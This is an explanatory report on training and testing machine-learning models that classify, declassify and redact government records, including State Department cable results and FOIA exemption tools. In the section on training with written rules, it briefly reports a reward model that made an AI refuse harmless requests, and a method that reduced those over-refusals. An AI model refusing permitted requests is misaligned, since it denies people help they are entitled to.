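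In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two human researchers spent a week improving methods for a pair of small models and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. AI agents then worked for five more days and reached 97 per cent, the most impressive recent figure. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the results vanished in production, so they are weak evidence that an agency's model would do as well.

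Developers could also try training classifiers without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that instead draws on what a model already knows. On one task, the method reached 80 per cent accuracy, as high as training on correct labels, while people reached an estimated 60 per cent. The human labels were perfectly consistent but often wrong, which also shows that agreement between reviewers doesn't prove accuracy.

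The method works only if the model already has a clear idea of the quality in question. It failed when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, because nothing in the model's general idea of a good poem suggested that rule. A model may have a reasonable general idea of harm to foreign relations, but it can't know from general reading that a particular source is still alive. Such methods can also pick up some other prominent feature instead of the truth, as *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns. In a set of cables, that feature could be how secret the text sounds.

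### Training on written rules

The rule-trained model in OpenAI's experiment learned from specific statements about each response, such as "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" or "refuses". Another language model estimated how likely each statement was to be true. Mu and colleagues gave each statement a weight and added the weighted total to the ordinary reward:

total reward = reward model's score + Σ (weight × probability that the statement is true)

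The researchers chose the weights so that the totals ranked responses as the written policy required. If a model refused a harmless request during training, the rules lowered its reward, even if no annotator had ever marked down a similar refusal. The method needed only 518 responses labelled by people. Adding the rules to the overcautious human-feedback reward model also reduced over-refusals by 16 per cent.

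This worked because the policy stated clearly which requests were harmless. If a classification guide states that private remarks by foreign officials need protection for 50 years, the same method will penalise a model for releasing the port remarks sooner. The model might then apply the guide's excessive restrictions more consistently than reviewers, who sometimes ignore or misread the guide.

Developers can also derive the rules from preferences, but those rules are likely to reproduce the bias. *AutoRule* (2025) uses a language model to extract rules from people's choices, and the extracted rules agree well with the data. If reviewers withheld every meeting summary, this method could produce the rule "withhold meeting summaries". An official could read and delete that rule, but it is much harder to find and remove a bias spread across a reward model's parameters.

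Rules also need a capable model to apply them. In Mu and colleagues' tests, the largest grading model judged the statements correctly about 94 per cent of the time and the smallest only 44 per cent, and larger graders led to fewer needless refusals. Mu and colleagues cautioned that the method suits clear, easily judged statements better than subjective ones. A grader can easily check whether a paragraph names a foreign official, but judging whether release would seriously harm relations with that official's government requires the same kind of discretion that the reviewers had.

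## What have experiments on released government records shown?

Researchers outside government have to work with released or leaked records. Their models can predict most of the decisions officials made about the secrecy of diplomatic cables. The experiments differ in whose decisions they treat as correct, and none had an independent measure of harm.

### Nearly a million cables

Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, ran the first large test, on State Department cables from 1973 to 1978. Drafters had marked each cable Secret, Confidential, Limited Official Use or Unclassified, and the models had to predict that marking. Limited Official Use restricted a cable's circulation, but the executive order of the time defined only Secret and Confidential, not Limited Official Use. After removing cables with missing text or other gaps, the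 researchers had 981,083 left.

The models used only what an official would know before sending a cable: the words of the message, the subject line, standard keywords, codes for topics and countries, the sender and recipient, and the responsible office. The researchers turned these into counts, including counts of up to 15,000 common words from the messages. They tried twelve kinds of algorithm, combined the best seven in a weighted vote, and tested the combined model on cables left out of its training.

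They measured recall, the share of the target cables that the model found, and precision, the share of the cables it flagged that really belonged to the target group:

| Target group | Compared with | Agreement with markings | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Official Use, Confidential and Secret | Unclassified | 87% | 90% | 89% |
| Confidential and Secret | Unclassified and Limited Official Use | 87% | 78% | 84% |
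| Secret | All others | 97% | 62% | 80% |
| Confidential and Secret | Unclassified only | 93% | 92% | 93% |

The paper's headline result, that the model found 90 per cent of classified cables with fewer than 11 per cent false positives, comes from the first row. "Classified" there includes Limited Official Use cables, which made up 46 per cent of the target group. "False positives" means the share of flagged cables that drafters had marked Unclassified. The model flagged 19 per cent of all Unclassified cables.

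The 11 per cent also depends on the share of cables in the test that carried some restriction, which was about 62 per cent. If that share had been 10 per cent and the model's two error rates had stayed the same, about two-thirds of the cables it flagged would have been Unclassified. The 97 per cent agreement on Secret cables is only three points above the 94 per cent that a program would have scored by never predicting "Secret".

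Agreement was 93 per cent when the researchers left out the Limited Official Use category. Removing a middle category makes any sorting task easier, but Souza and colleagues also said the label's vagueness had lowered agreement. Officials' decisions may be more predictable when they follow a written definition.

### The signs of a secret cable

Many of the best predictors are unsurprising. Drafters marked as Secret 93 per cent of the cables sent to Washington from the strategic arms talks and 46 per cent of cables with the keyword "missiles", but only 7 of 7,157 cables about textiles. About 15 per cent of cables on Middle Eastern countries were Secret, and 2 per cent of those on Latin America. The date did not help with prediction, because the level of secrecy hardly changed between Henry Kissinger's time as Secretary of State and the first two years of President Jimmy Carter, who had promised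 a more open foreign policy.

Other predictors have more to do with officials' status. In 1974 the State Department created special designations for messages involving its most senior officials, and 87 per cent of the cables with one of these designations, CAT-C, were classified Secret. Senior officials handle more sensitive business, but they may also overclassify their own messages. A model trained on the markings would learn the association either way.

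### What the misclassified cables revealed

Souza and colleagues examined the Unclassified cables that the model had rated most likely to be classified. In hundreds of cases, the database had recorded the wrong classification. One cable described Japanese sensitivity about American inspections of nuclear facilities, but its text showed it had been Confidential. Other cables had reached Washington as Secret and been forwarded to another post as Unclassified. Some were correctly recorded as Unclassified, but experts with security clearances said they would have been highly sensitive at the time. One of these reported what a confidential informant had told American diplomats about the kidnapping of the Cypriot president's son.

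These are examples of underclassification or bad record-keeping. The researchers also reported many cases of overclassification, but gave no count of either. One Secret cable only confirms a week's hotel booking in Cairo for two visitors. It may be overclassified, or the visitors may have been on a sensitive mission that the text doesn't mention.

The researchers also took cables on which the model and the drafter disagreed, removed the markings, and showed them to two experts, who sided with the model more often than with the drafter. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a model can correct some of the mistakes in the labels it was trained on. But the researchers didn't publish how often the experts sided with the model. And if drafters habitually overclassified some kind of cable and the model learned the habit, the experts wouldn't have seen those cables, because the model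 and the drafters agreed on them.

Souza and colleagues argued that the consistency of a model's data limits how accurate the model can be. That limit applies to how well the model agrees with the labels, but not necessarily to how good its decisions are.

### Missing and still-secret cables

Officials had since declassified every cable in the experiment, including the 332,789 that were once Confidential or Secret. For another 410,539 cables, the public files contained only basic details such as the sender and date. Drafters had marked about 73 per cent of these Unclassified, and agencies withheld many of them to protect personal information. But the 410,539 cables also included 21,474 marked Secret, nearly a fifth of all the Secret cables in the collection.

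The experiment therefore tested how well a model predicts a cable's original marking, not how well it identifies the cables that reviewers still want to protect. The State Department's own system, trained on declassification decisions, has to identify those cables.

A further 128,026 cables had lost their text, including 22 per cent of Secret cables but only 6.5 per cent of those marked Unclassified or Limited Official Use. According to the National Archives, the State Department lost some of the data when it changed computer systems and deliberately deleted some telegrams. Most of the missing cables date from 1975 and 1976, and several gaps coincide with controversial episodes under Kissinger, including the weeks around his meeting with Indonesia's president before the invasion of East Timor. Many of the messages survive on microfilm. Souza and colleagues did not claim to know anyone's motive,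 but if officials used secrecy to hide misconduct in those weeks, the experiment was unlikely to detect it.

Incomplete records also changed the mix of cables. The researchers dropped more than 600,000 cables that had no keywords, including about half of all the Unclassified cables but only a tenth of the Secret ones. They expected complete data to improve the model's accuracy, but it could also reduce accuracy if the missing cables are harder to judge. Still, the topics and embassies with the most secrets ranked much the same whether or not the researchers counted the withheld cables.

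### When the text contains the answer

Diplomatic cables often carry their classification markings in the text, such as a "(C)" before each Confidential paragraph. A model can use these to reproduce a drafter's decision without learning anything about the subject. In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these markings on cables that WikiLeaks had published.

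They removed paragraph codes, phrases such as "this cable is classified SECRET", and standard notices about distribution. They then built a set of 16,000 cables, about half of them sensitive, counting Limited Official Use as sensitive. Logistic regression, a simple method that gives each word a weight, agreed with the official markings on 99.0 per cent of the raw cables and 86.3 per cent of the cleaned set. The comparison isn't exact, because the cleaned set is a sample with its own balance of cables. The best of the six models, an older language model called BERT, reached 89.1 per cent on the cleaned set.

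The cables may still contain clues to their markings, such as length. The median sensitive cable had 276 words, and the median non-sensitive one had 64. Length alone predicted the markings much less well than any of the models did, but a model could use it along with other clues. The researchers also checked that the 15 most important words for each group were ordinary English, but this check would not reveal rarer clues.

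In a follow-up paper, *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads the beginning and end of each cable. Its main version reached 90.7 per cent agreement. They observed that the reasons for classifying a cable tend to appear near its beginning or end. A drafter has little reason to include such a passage in an unclassified cable, so its presence could reveal the classification as surely as a marking. The system did worse when it read more of the beginning instead of the end. This may be because it missed some of these passages, or because many cables end with the diplomat's own assessment.

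A fuller version achieved recall of 93.5 per cent, compared with 86.7 per cent for BERT. Based on the published figures, it also flagged about 11 per cent of non-sensitive cables, up from 8 per cent.

Leaked markings probably affected the 1970s experiment less. Souza and colleagues dropped one-letter words, which would have removed the paragraph codes, but apparently kept words such as "secret". If those words had revealed most of the labels, agreement would probably have been closer to 99 per cent than to 87.

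Whether markings in the text are a flaw in the data depends on what the model is for. A new cable won't yet have a marking, so a tool meant to suggest one would get misleading scores if tested on cables that already contain them. At the 25-year review, the old markings are available and a model may legitimately use them, but the risk is that it will repeat the drafter's decision when it is supposed to reassess it.

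Labels for whole cables also don't show which paragraphs are sensitive. *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016), an earlier experiment with leaked cables from four embassies, recorded a marking for each paragraph and gave each document the highest one. Under that rule, the invented port cable would be labeled Secret, and a model trained only on document labels would have to infer that the newspaper summary in it was harmless.

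### Testing a freedom of information exemption

Researchers have also built classifiers for Freedom of Information Act exemptions, mostly for the deliberative process privilege. This privilege lets agencies withhold internal advice and opinions given before a decision, to encourage frank discussion. It is unrelated to national security, but the experiments are still useful here because the researchers had experts relabel the records instead of relying on agencies' decisions.

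Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021), in *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, wanted documents that agencies had withheld under the privilege and later released, but couldn't find enough. They instead used the papers of Elena Kagan and Cynthia Rice, two of Bill Clinton's White House advisers. Baron, a lawyer and expert on the Act, labelled about 2,700 paragraphs as exempt or not. A second lawyer independently labelled 447 of them.

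The two lawyers agreed on 83 per cent of those 447 paragraphs. Of the 75 they disagreed on, the second lawyer would have withheld 69 and Baron only 6. Many of the disputed paragraphs came from talking points for officials' public appearances, on which courts had disagreed. When the lawyers met to settle their differences, they chose to withhold 62 of the 75. Even expert labels can therefore be biased towards secrecy, including after the experts have settled their disagreements.

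The instructions also favoured withholding. Since 2016 the law has allowed agencies to withhold such material only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would cause harm. The lawyers did not apply this test, because it requires knowledge of agency policy and current events. They also treated final versions as drafts. A model that matched their labels perfectly would flag some paragraphs that the law requires agencies to release.

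The researchers scored their models with F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either one is low. The best models scored 70 to 83 per cent when the training and test paragraphs came from the same adviser's files and had been labelled by the same lawyer. The best scores fell to between 54 and 57 per cent when the researchers trained on one adviser's files and tested on the other's. One model's most important words included "vouchers" and "radiation", which reflect the topics of particular files and would be of little use elsewhere.

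In another test, they trained a model on the second lawyer's labels and compared its output with Baron's labels for different Kagan files. The model flagged 91 per cent of the paragraphs that Baron considered exempt, but he considered only 36.5 per cent of the paragraphs it flagged to be exempt. That means it flagged nearly 80 per cent of all the paragraphs, when Baron would have withheld 32 per cent. The second lawyer's stricter reading may explain part of the excess, and the training files probably explain some of it too, since about half their paragraphs were exempt.

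The British research that Baron and colleagues describe is closer to declassification. It used 3,801 government documents, 13 per cent of which contained sensitive information about international relations, personal matters or both. The documents are too sensitive to share, so other researchers can't check the results on them.

### New labels for single sentences

Branting, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *Decision support for detecting sensitive text in government records*, relabelled the Clinton papers to train the FOIA Assistant, a tool that suggests redactions to agency staff. They labelled a sentence "Always Deliberative" only if it would count as deliberation without any context. Baron had marked a factual paragraph about an online mathematics quiz exempt because it followed the words "The president could:", but under the new rule its sentences were not deliberative.

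This removes one source of excessive withholding, but the model can no longer use information about who wrote a sentence or whether the decision is still pending. BERT again performed best overall. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on deliberative sentences and its accuracy on other sentences, was between 72 and 80 per cent.

Branting and colleagues left out one batch of papers because only 8 per cent of its sentences were deliberative, compared with 25 to 44 per cent in the others. But Baron had labelled every document in that batch's files that the exemption could cover, so it may be closest to what an agency would encounter. With so few deliberative sentences, false alarms would make up a much larger share of what the model flagged.

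### Tests with newer language models

Language models can attempt the same task without training on past decisions, but how much they mark as exempt depends on the instructions. *Using ChatGPT for the FOIA Exemption 5 Deliberative Process Privilege* (Baron, Rollings and Oard, 2023) tested ChatGPT-3.5 on 1,719 of the Clinton paragraphs. When asked a simple question, the model labelled 27 per cent definitely or possibly exempt. When the researchers also asked for reasons and case law and included the document's header, the share rose to 50 per cent, although these changes did not alter the correct answers. The model was no more accurate than the earlier classifiers.

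In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) tested two newer models, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the sentence labels from the FOIA Assistant. Qwen3.5 9B is small enough to run on an agency's own computers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash is a low-cost commercial model.

| Model | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the labels | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen, simple question | 46% | 71% |
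| Qwen, with reasoning steps and examples | 80% | 54% |
| Gemini, simple question | 81% | 55% |

Larooij and Graus favoured high recall because they consider a missed sensitive passage worse than an unnecessary redaction. Their test set had 4,502 sentences, and 1,291 were deliberative. Compared with BERT, the better Qwen method would find about 116 more deliberative sentences but wrongly flag about 530 more non-deliberative ones. A developer's choice of score can therefore lead to a model that flags more text, even if the labels stay the same.

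The newer models may do better on unfamiliar records. In the hardest batch, BERT found 57 per cent of the deliberative sentences after training on other files, while the better Qwen method found 75 per cent with similar precision. Stronger models might improve on this, but testing them against these labels could not show whether releasing a record would cause harm.

### What counted as the correct answer

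| Experiment | Correct answer | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Souza and colleagues | The drafter's original marking | Whether the marking was justified |
| Zainab and colleagues | The drafter's marking, reduced to two groups | Whether the marking was justified |
| Baron and colleagues | The opinion of one or two lawyers | The legal test of foreseeable harm |
| Branting and colleagues | A new label for each sentence | Foreseeable harm and the rest of the document |

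The cable experiments show that diplomats marked cables fairly consistently, but not whether their judgments were sound. Using the lawyers' labels avoids copying an agency's habits, but those labels depend on the lawyers' own reading of the law.

In the best test on the 1970s cables, the model's labels differed from the drafters' on about 7 per cent of cables. If the drafters mislabelled 20 per cent of the cables, the model must have reproduced their errors on at least 13 per cent of all the cables.

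## What happened when agencies put such models to work?

Unlike outside researchers, the State Department has the full text of its classified cables and its reviewers' decisions about them. It trained a model on those decisions in 2022 and used it on a whole year's cables in 2023. The model agreed with the reviewers nearly all the time on the cables it decided, but high agreement was easy to reach because the reviewers had released nearly all the cables. State's figures measure how well the model predicted its reviewers' decisions, not whether those decisions were right. No other agency appears to have published as much.

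### How State built its model

State's reviewers used to go through about 100,000 cables a year by hand and release 98 or 99 per cent of them. Eric Stein, the official who proposed the project, wondered why so many people were doing a job that so rarely ended in a decision to withhold. His account is in the transcript of the Office of Government Information Services' *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023). Jeffery Charlston, who runs State's review division, wrote for the American Historical Association (2023) that the number of cables the department had to review would grow to more than 650,000 a year by 2030.

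The pilot ran from October 2022 to January 2023. Five data scientists trained a model on cables that drafters had marked Confidential or Secret in 1995 and 1996, and that reviewers had decided in 2020 and 2021 to declassify or exempt. Stein told the committee that his team "assumed that our human reviews from 1995 and 1996 were perfect", and called this a risk. The first versions of the model agreed with reviewers only 50 or 60 per cent of the time. The team later found that some of the strange results came from badly structured data rather than from the cables.

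Published accounts give different training years because State trained the model more than once. For the pilot, it trained the model on decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996 and tested it on cables from 1997. For the first live review, which covered cables from 1998, it added the 1997 decisions to the training data, and it later retrained the model on a sample of the 1998 cables. FedScoop's Microsoft-sponsored article *How the State Department used AI and machine learning* correctly gives 1995 and 1996 for the pilot, and the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) correctly gives 1995 to 1997 for the project as a whole.

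State had a practical reason to retrain its model because old labels reflect reviewers' concerns at the time, and a subject that was harmless in 2021 might be delicate in 2023. New cables also cover new subjects. Each round of retraining therefore brings the model closer to current reviewers' habits, whether good or bad.

### The test on cables from 1997

The State Department applies two thresholds to the model's scores. In its diagrams, cables that score below 0.10 are to be declassified and those that score above 0.90 are to be exempted. A person reviews anything in between.

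The full results are in the State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023), a set of slides. State did not publish the reviewers' decisions on the undecided cables separately, but reviewers exempted 3.47 per cent of the whole test set, so the missing figures can be worked out:

| Model's decision | Cables | Reviewers declassified | Reviewers exempted |
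|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify | 48,707 | 48,361 | 346 |
| Exempt | 883 | 164 | 719 |
| Undecided | 28,433 | about 26,790 | about 1,640 |
| All cables | 78,023 | about 75,320 | about 2,710 |

The slides with these results give the lower threshold as 0.01, not 0.10, and the results fit 0.01 better. Reviewers had exempted about 6 per cent of the undecided cables. If those cables had all scored above 0.10 and the scores were accurate probabilities, the share should have been more than 10 per cent. Reviewers had also exempted 0.71 per cent of the cables that the model would declassify, as expected with a threshold of 0.01. The evidence is inconclusive because the scores were less accurate at the other end of the scale, where reviewers had exempted only 81 per cent of the cables that scored above 0.90. But 0.10 was probably a round number for the diagram. With a threshold of 0.01, the model proposes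 a cable for release only if it estimates less than a 1 in 100 chance of an exemption.

Charlston described the model as "overprotective" by design, because it agreed with reviewers on 99.29 per cent of the cables it declassified and only 81.43 per cent of those it exempted. However, it released 346 cables that reviewers had exempted and exempted 164 that they had released, so it favoured release in more than two-thirds of their disagreements. Of the cables it decided, it exempted 883, fewer than the 1,065 that reviewers had exempted. The system was cautious in that it passed over a third of all cables to people.

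So in this test the model did not amplify its reviewers' secrecy, at least in the decisions it made by itself. State's figures don't show whether it copied their mistakes. Suppose that a quarter of the 1,065 exemptions, about 266, were unnecessary. The model could have corrected all of them, if they were among the 346 cables it released, or copied all of them, if they were among the 719 it also exempted. It would certainly have copied some only if more than 346 of the exemptions, about a third, were unnecessary.

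### Is 97 to 99 per cent agreement impressive?

State officials have given different figures for the model's performance. The department's official report on freedom of information for 2023, which its slides reproduce, gave 97 to 99 per cent agreement with human reviewers. The department's chief data scientist told the advisory committee "something around 96%". Stein gave 97 per cent at an event that October, according to ExecutiveGov (2023), and added that some of the other 3 per cent were data problems, not review decisions. The slides give 98.97 per cent for the cables that the model decided.

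These figures mean little without the base rate, the share of cables that reviewers release anyway. A program that released every cable without reading any of them would have agreed with the reviewers on 96.53 per cent of the 1997 cables. State's own slide includes this figure, labelled as a baseline. But the comparison flatters the model, because the 96.53 per cent covers all 78,023 cables and the 98.97 per cent leaves out the 28,433 that the model found hard. On the 49,590 cables that the model did decide, releasing everything would have scored 97.85 per cent:

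| On the 49,590 cables the model decided | Agreement with reviewers | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 97.85% | 1,065 |
| State's model | 98.97% | 510 |

The model's real advantage was therefore about one percentage point, not the two and a half that the slide suggests. At 97 per cent, the bottom of the advertised range, it would have done worse than a program that did nothing.

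The test is even harder to pass for the 1998 cables. *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, a poster by the State staff who worked on the project (Stehle, Gersch and colleagues, 2024), reports that State declassified 98 per cent of them as far as its own interests went. Releasing everything would therefore have scored about 98 per cent. The poster puts the new process's accuracy at 99 per cent, give or take one point, a range that includes 98. The comparison is slightly circular because the model made the final decisions on most of these cables, but reviewers' spot checks of its releases suggest that this changes the 98 per cent very little.

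The model's one-point gain in agreement over releasing everything was still substantial, because that rule disagreed with the reviewers on only two cables in a hundred. The model had fewer than half as many disagreements. Of the 883 cables it exempted, the reviewers also exempted 719, compared with about 19 if it had chosen at random. It found 68 per cent of the reviewers' exemptions among the cables it decided. The model had learned a good deal about what reviewers withhold, which makes it useful to the department but would also allow it to inherit their mistakes.

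The National Security Archive, a private group that collects declassified documents, asked in *Questions for the State Dept. After News it Launched a Pilot Program* (2023) whether the model had learned from agencies' first decisions or from decisions that had survived an appeal. It pointed out that agencies release more on appeal about a third of the time, and that the interagency panel usually overrules them. State's training labels came from its routine 25-year review, so they were first decisions. In September 2023, a member of the advisory committee asked whether State's freedom of information pilot would learn from contested decisions. Stein replied that State had not done this but that it was "a great idea".

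Another member, Jason Baron, worried about the opposite error. If a model is 98 per cent accurate on a million documents, it makes 20,000 mistakes, and one of them might put a secret in the *Washington Post*. Stein replied, "Should we just not release anything then"? Both were talking about records that State might wrongly release, and an official is unlikely to get into trouble because a model kept a harmless cable secret.

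### The 1998 cables and two quality checks

The State Department began using the model on the 1998 cables in the spring of 2023. The model did a year's manual work in about 20 minutes. Of 121,536 cables, it marked 72,891 to declassify and 1,427 to exempt, and left 47,218 undecided.

Reviewers then checked all 1,427 of the exemptions and a random sample of 1,587 releases. They used the results to retrain the model, which now made a confident decision on about 92 per cent of cables instead of 61 per cent. After that they did a second check. Stehle and colleagues give the agreement they expected each time as well as what they found:

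| Check | Model's decision | Cables checked | Expected agreement | Actual agreement | Decisions that reviewers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Exempt | 1,427 | 81.4% | 86.9% | about 187 |
| First | Declassify | 1,587 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 1 or 2 |
| Second | Exempt | 405 | 85.0% | 58.1% | about 170 |
| Second | Declassify | 2,037 | 99.0% | 99.5% | about 10 |

The expected figures for the first check are the results of the 1997 test, and the model did slightly better on both kinds of decision. In the second check, reviewers still agreed with most of its decisions to release. If they would have rejected 0.5 per cent of what State released based on the model's decisions, that would be about 500 cables.

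However, reviewers rejected about 170 of the 405 exemptions in the second check when they should have rejected about 61, a gap far too large to be chance. Stehle and colleagues blamed "a misinterpretation of declassification guidance" and wrote that State resolved the problem by going over the policy with its reviewers again.

The reviewers may have misread the guidance during the second check and rejected exemptions that it called for. In that case, the model's decisions would have matched State's policy more closely than the reviewers' did, and the extra instruction would have made the reviewers withhold more. This is the more natural reading, since State says it fixed the problem by instructing people.

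The misreading could also have happened earlier. If reviewers had wrongly accepted some exemptions in the first check, the retrained model would have learned the mistake and applied it to new cables. The second check would then have shown that the model was withholding too much. In that case, a few hundred new labels would have been enough for the model to inherit overclassification from its reviewers. Stehle and colleagues did not publish the disputed cables, the guidance or the agreement rate after the problem was resolved, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

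On either reading, State judged the disagreement by its own guidance. Nobody asked whether the guidance protected too much, or whether releasing any of the 170 cables would have done harm. The episode does show that a model's score depends on which human judgments it is compared with. A model that scored 87 per cent against one set of judgments scored 58 per cent against another a few months later, and State concluded that people were at fault. Charlston had already written that AI was "drawing attention to human inconsistencies and errors".

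### People decided every exemption

State allowed the model to release a cable without a person reading it, but required human review before withholding one. Reviewers looked at every proposed exemption, every undecided cable and a sample of the releases. People decided about 20 per cent of the 1998 cables, and State accepted the model's decision on the rest, about 97,000 cables. State exempted roughly 2,400 cables, all of them after human review.

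This human review protects against a model that withholds too much, provided that reviewers do not simply defer to it. It does not protect against the reviewers' own overclassification, which directly affects the final decision. Using the model may even make that problem worse, because reviewers who once saw mostly harmless cables now see mostly those the model has marked as doubtful or secret.

The model made most of the decisions on 1998 cables, so if State uses them as labels for a later version, that version will learn partly from the earlier model's decisions. State has said the model needs continuous training with input from "humans and technology" but hasn't explained how it treats decisions that no person made.

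### Why old cables are an easy case

Only 2 per cent of the cables were exempted, an unusually low share, so overclassification by State itself can affect at most 2 per cent of them. A model trained at an agency that withholds half its records, which is closer to the government-wide rate, would learn from far more decisions to withhold, and so might copy far more mistakes.

Cables are also unusually well suited to machine review. Their headers, tags and format stay the same from year to year, and State held hundreds of thousands that reviewers had already judged. Results from cables may not carry over to email. Stein expected the model to break down on an email with several kinds of attachment. Scale was also not a problem for State in the 1990s, but it classified about 12 million emails in 2018 alone, and those will come up for review in 2043.

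The 98 per cent figure also doesn't account for other agencies. It counts cables that contain nothing State itself wants to protect, but such a cable can stay secret if another agency objects, as the CIA might to the third paragraph of the port cable.

The model was poor at spotting such cases. Charlston wrote that other agencies' information "confused the algorithm", and Stein explained that there were too few examples to learn from. State continued to find them with keyword searches, and by June 2024 it was working on a separate model for referrals. It has not published how many of the 1998 cables it referred or how many of those the other agencies released. The overclassification that matters most to historians may be in the referred cables, since they concern intelligence and military affairs.

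State has moved further towards release since then. Since June 2026, other agencies have been able to declassify most of its information dated 2006 or earlier without asking it first, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *ISOO Notice 2026-03* (2026). State is atypical in giving up its right to object to so much old material, and its reviewers' decisions are probably among the labels least biased towards secrecy that any American agency could offer.

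### Other tools for classified records

State still uses its model. Timothy Kootz, the official now in charge of the programme, said in May 2026 that its AI tools review cables "faster and more consistently than a human team". He expects the cable workload to grow fivefold in the coming years. Kootz was speaking on a panel sponsored by a software vendor, and he gave no new figures (Federal News Network, *Agencies look to AI, automation amid growth in digital records*, 2026).

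Other agencies have described their tools mainly to the Public Interest Declassification Board. The table draws on the Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar year 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026). The last row comes from CIO Dive's report of remarks by Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence.

| Agency | Tool or project | What officials have described | Date |
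|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Advanced Computer Tools to Identify Classified Information | Helps derivative classifiers to recognise nuclear secrets | May 2024 |
| Air Force | Battering Ram | Turns classification guides into machine-readable rules and finds contradictions between them | July 2024 |
| Pentagon, with the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland | Models for declassification | Tests on real data to find out which models are suitable | May 2025 |
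| CIA | Several tools | Speed up parts of declassification and public release | July 2025 |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence | AI review of the Kennedy files | Much faster than having people read every page | June 2025 |

None of these accounts includes an error rate. The Public Interest Declassification Board described the CIA's briefing at agency headquarters as classified, so it may have included figures that the public can't see. ARLIS plans to extend its models to freedom of information requests, the review of books and articles written by former officials, and decisions about sharing secrets with foreign governments. For each use, the labels would come from a different set of reviewers working under different rules.

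The tools also differ in what they could inherit. Battering Ram works from written guides, so its mistakes would come from those guides. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, has worked on the guides themselves, merging 65 into one and removing contradictions. That should make any later automation more consistent, but it won't reduce secrecy unless someone also questions what the merged guide protects. It is unclear from the accounts of the CIA and ARLIS tools whether they rely on past decisions, written rules or both.

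### Tools for freedom of information requests

State used its cable model for declassification, though early news reports sometimes described it as a freedom of information tool. In its own report on freedom of information, State called the declassification programme "separate from FOIA". State considered extending the model to redactions under the Freedom of Information Act and found that it wasn't ready. According to Stein, software could reliably pick out email addresses, names and some other private data, but it couldn't handle the exemption for internal deliberation, which involves a test of foreseeable harm. He knew people feared that a model would apply that exemption to everything.

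The State Department instead built a search aid, the 360 FOIA Matching Tool, which compares a new request with earlier ones and looks for documents that the department has already released. No classifier decides what to withhold. The department also hopes to process each document only once and publish it with a single set of redactions. If those redactions went too far, every later requester would receive the same ones. Excessive redactions would then be passed on by copying, which is simpler than a model learning to make them.

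Other departments are going further. On 26 September 2026 the *Washington Post* published an investigation into the use of AI to help decide which records the public can see. According to Yildirim (2026), in *Trump Admin Is Reportedly Giving FOIA Requests an AI Makeover*, which summarises it, the Post found these tools:

- Customs and Border Protection, part of the Department of Homeland Security, is acquiring one from Google.
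- The Department of Health and Human Services is developing its own, called FRED, with a contractor it has not named.
- The Interior Department uses tools from Microsoft.
- The Justice Department uses tools from a company called Veritone.

Employees still review the tools' recommendations, and the government expects processing times to fall significantly. An expert on the Act at the University of Florida told the Post that AI could become "a very powerful tool for secrecy". The summary contains no measurements to support or contradict that prediction, and no information on whether any of the four tools learned from an agency's past redactions.

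Robles (30 November 2026) reported in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website* that the Department of Health and Human Services was testing AI on FOIA requests, with the stated aim of making its programme more efficient and responsive.

Agencies are under strong pressure to automate. Across the 15 cabinet departments and ten independent agencies, full-time freedom of information staff fell by 16 per cent in fiscal year 2025 while backlogs rose by 27 per cent, according to the Office of Government Information Services' *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The public made a record 1.7 million requests that year. An agency under this pressure will notice immediately if a tool saves time, but may never learn that it blacks out too much.

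Agencies aren't required to test how these tools affect disclosure. Adam Marshall, a lawyer who has litigated FOIA requests for journalists for more than a decade, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* in September 2026 that the Justice Department had still not issued guidance on using AI to process requests, although an advisory subcommittee had called for it in 2024. FOIA processing also isn't on the White House budget office's list of AI uses that it presumes to be high-impact and that need extra precautions. Marshall wants agencies to test whether each tool helps them disclose more of what the law requires, and faster.

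State's cable model appears to be the only tool described here, for either regime, with published error rates. Those rates measure how often the model's output differed from State reviewers' decisions on old cables, nearly all of which the department was going to release.

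## Would human reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Agencies usually answer worries about biased models by saying that people check the results. The State Department's 2024 slides state that "humans will always be in the loop" and list four jobs for them: labelling training data, checking quality, reviewing cables that the model classifies with low confidence, and noticing when the subjects of cables change. Government Executive (2023) quoted a department official as saying that AI would do "the tedious parts" and leave the critical decisions to staff.

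Human review can correct the model's mistakes only if reviewers notice them and are willing to overrule the model. In experiments, people generally did better with a good model than alone, but they also tended to follow its mistakes. None of the experiments involved agency staff doing a real 25-year review.

### Derivative classifiers with two kinds of tool

The closest evidence comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which works on American nuclear weapons. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) reports two experiments there with technical experts who work as derivative classifiers.

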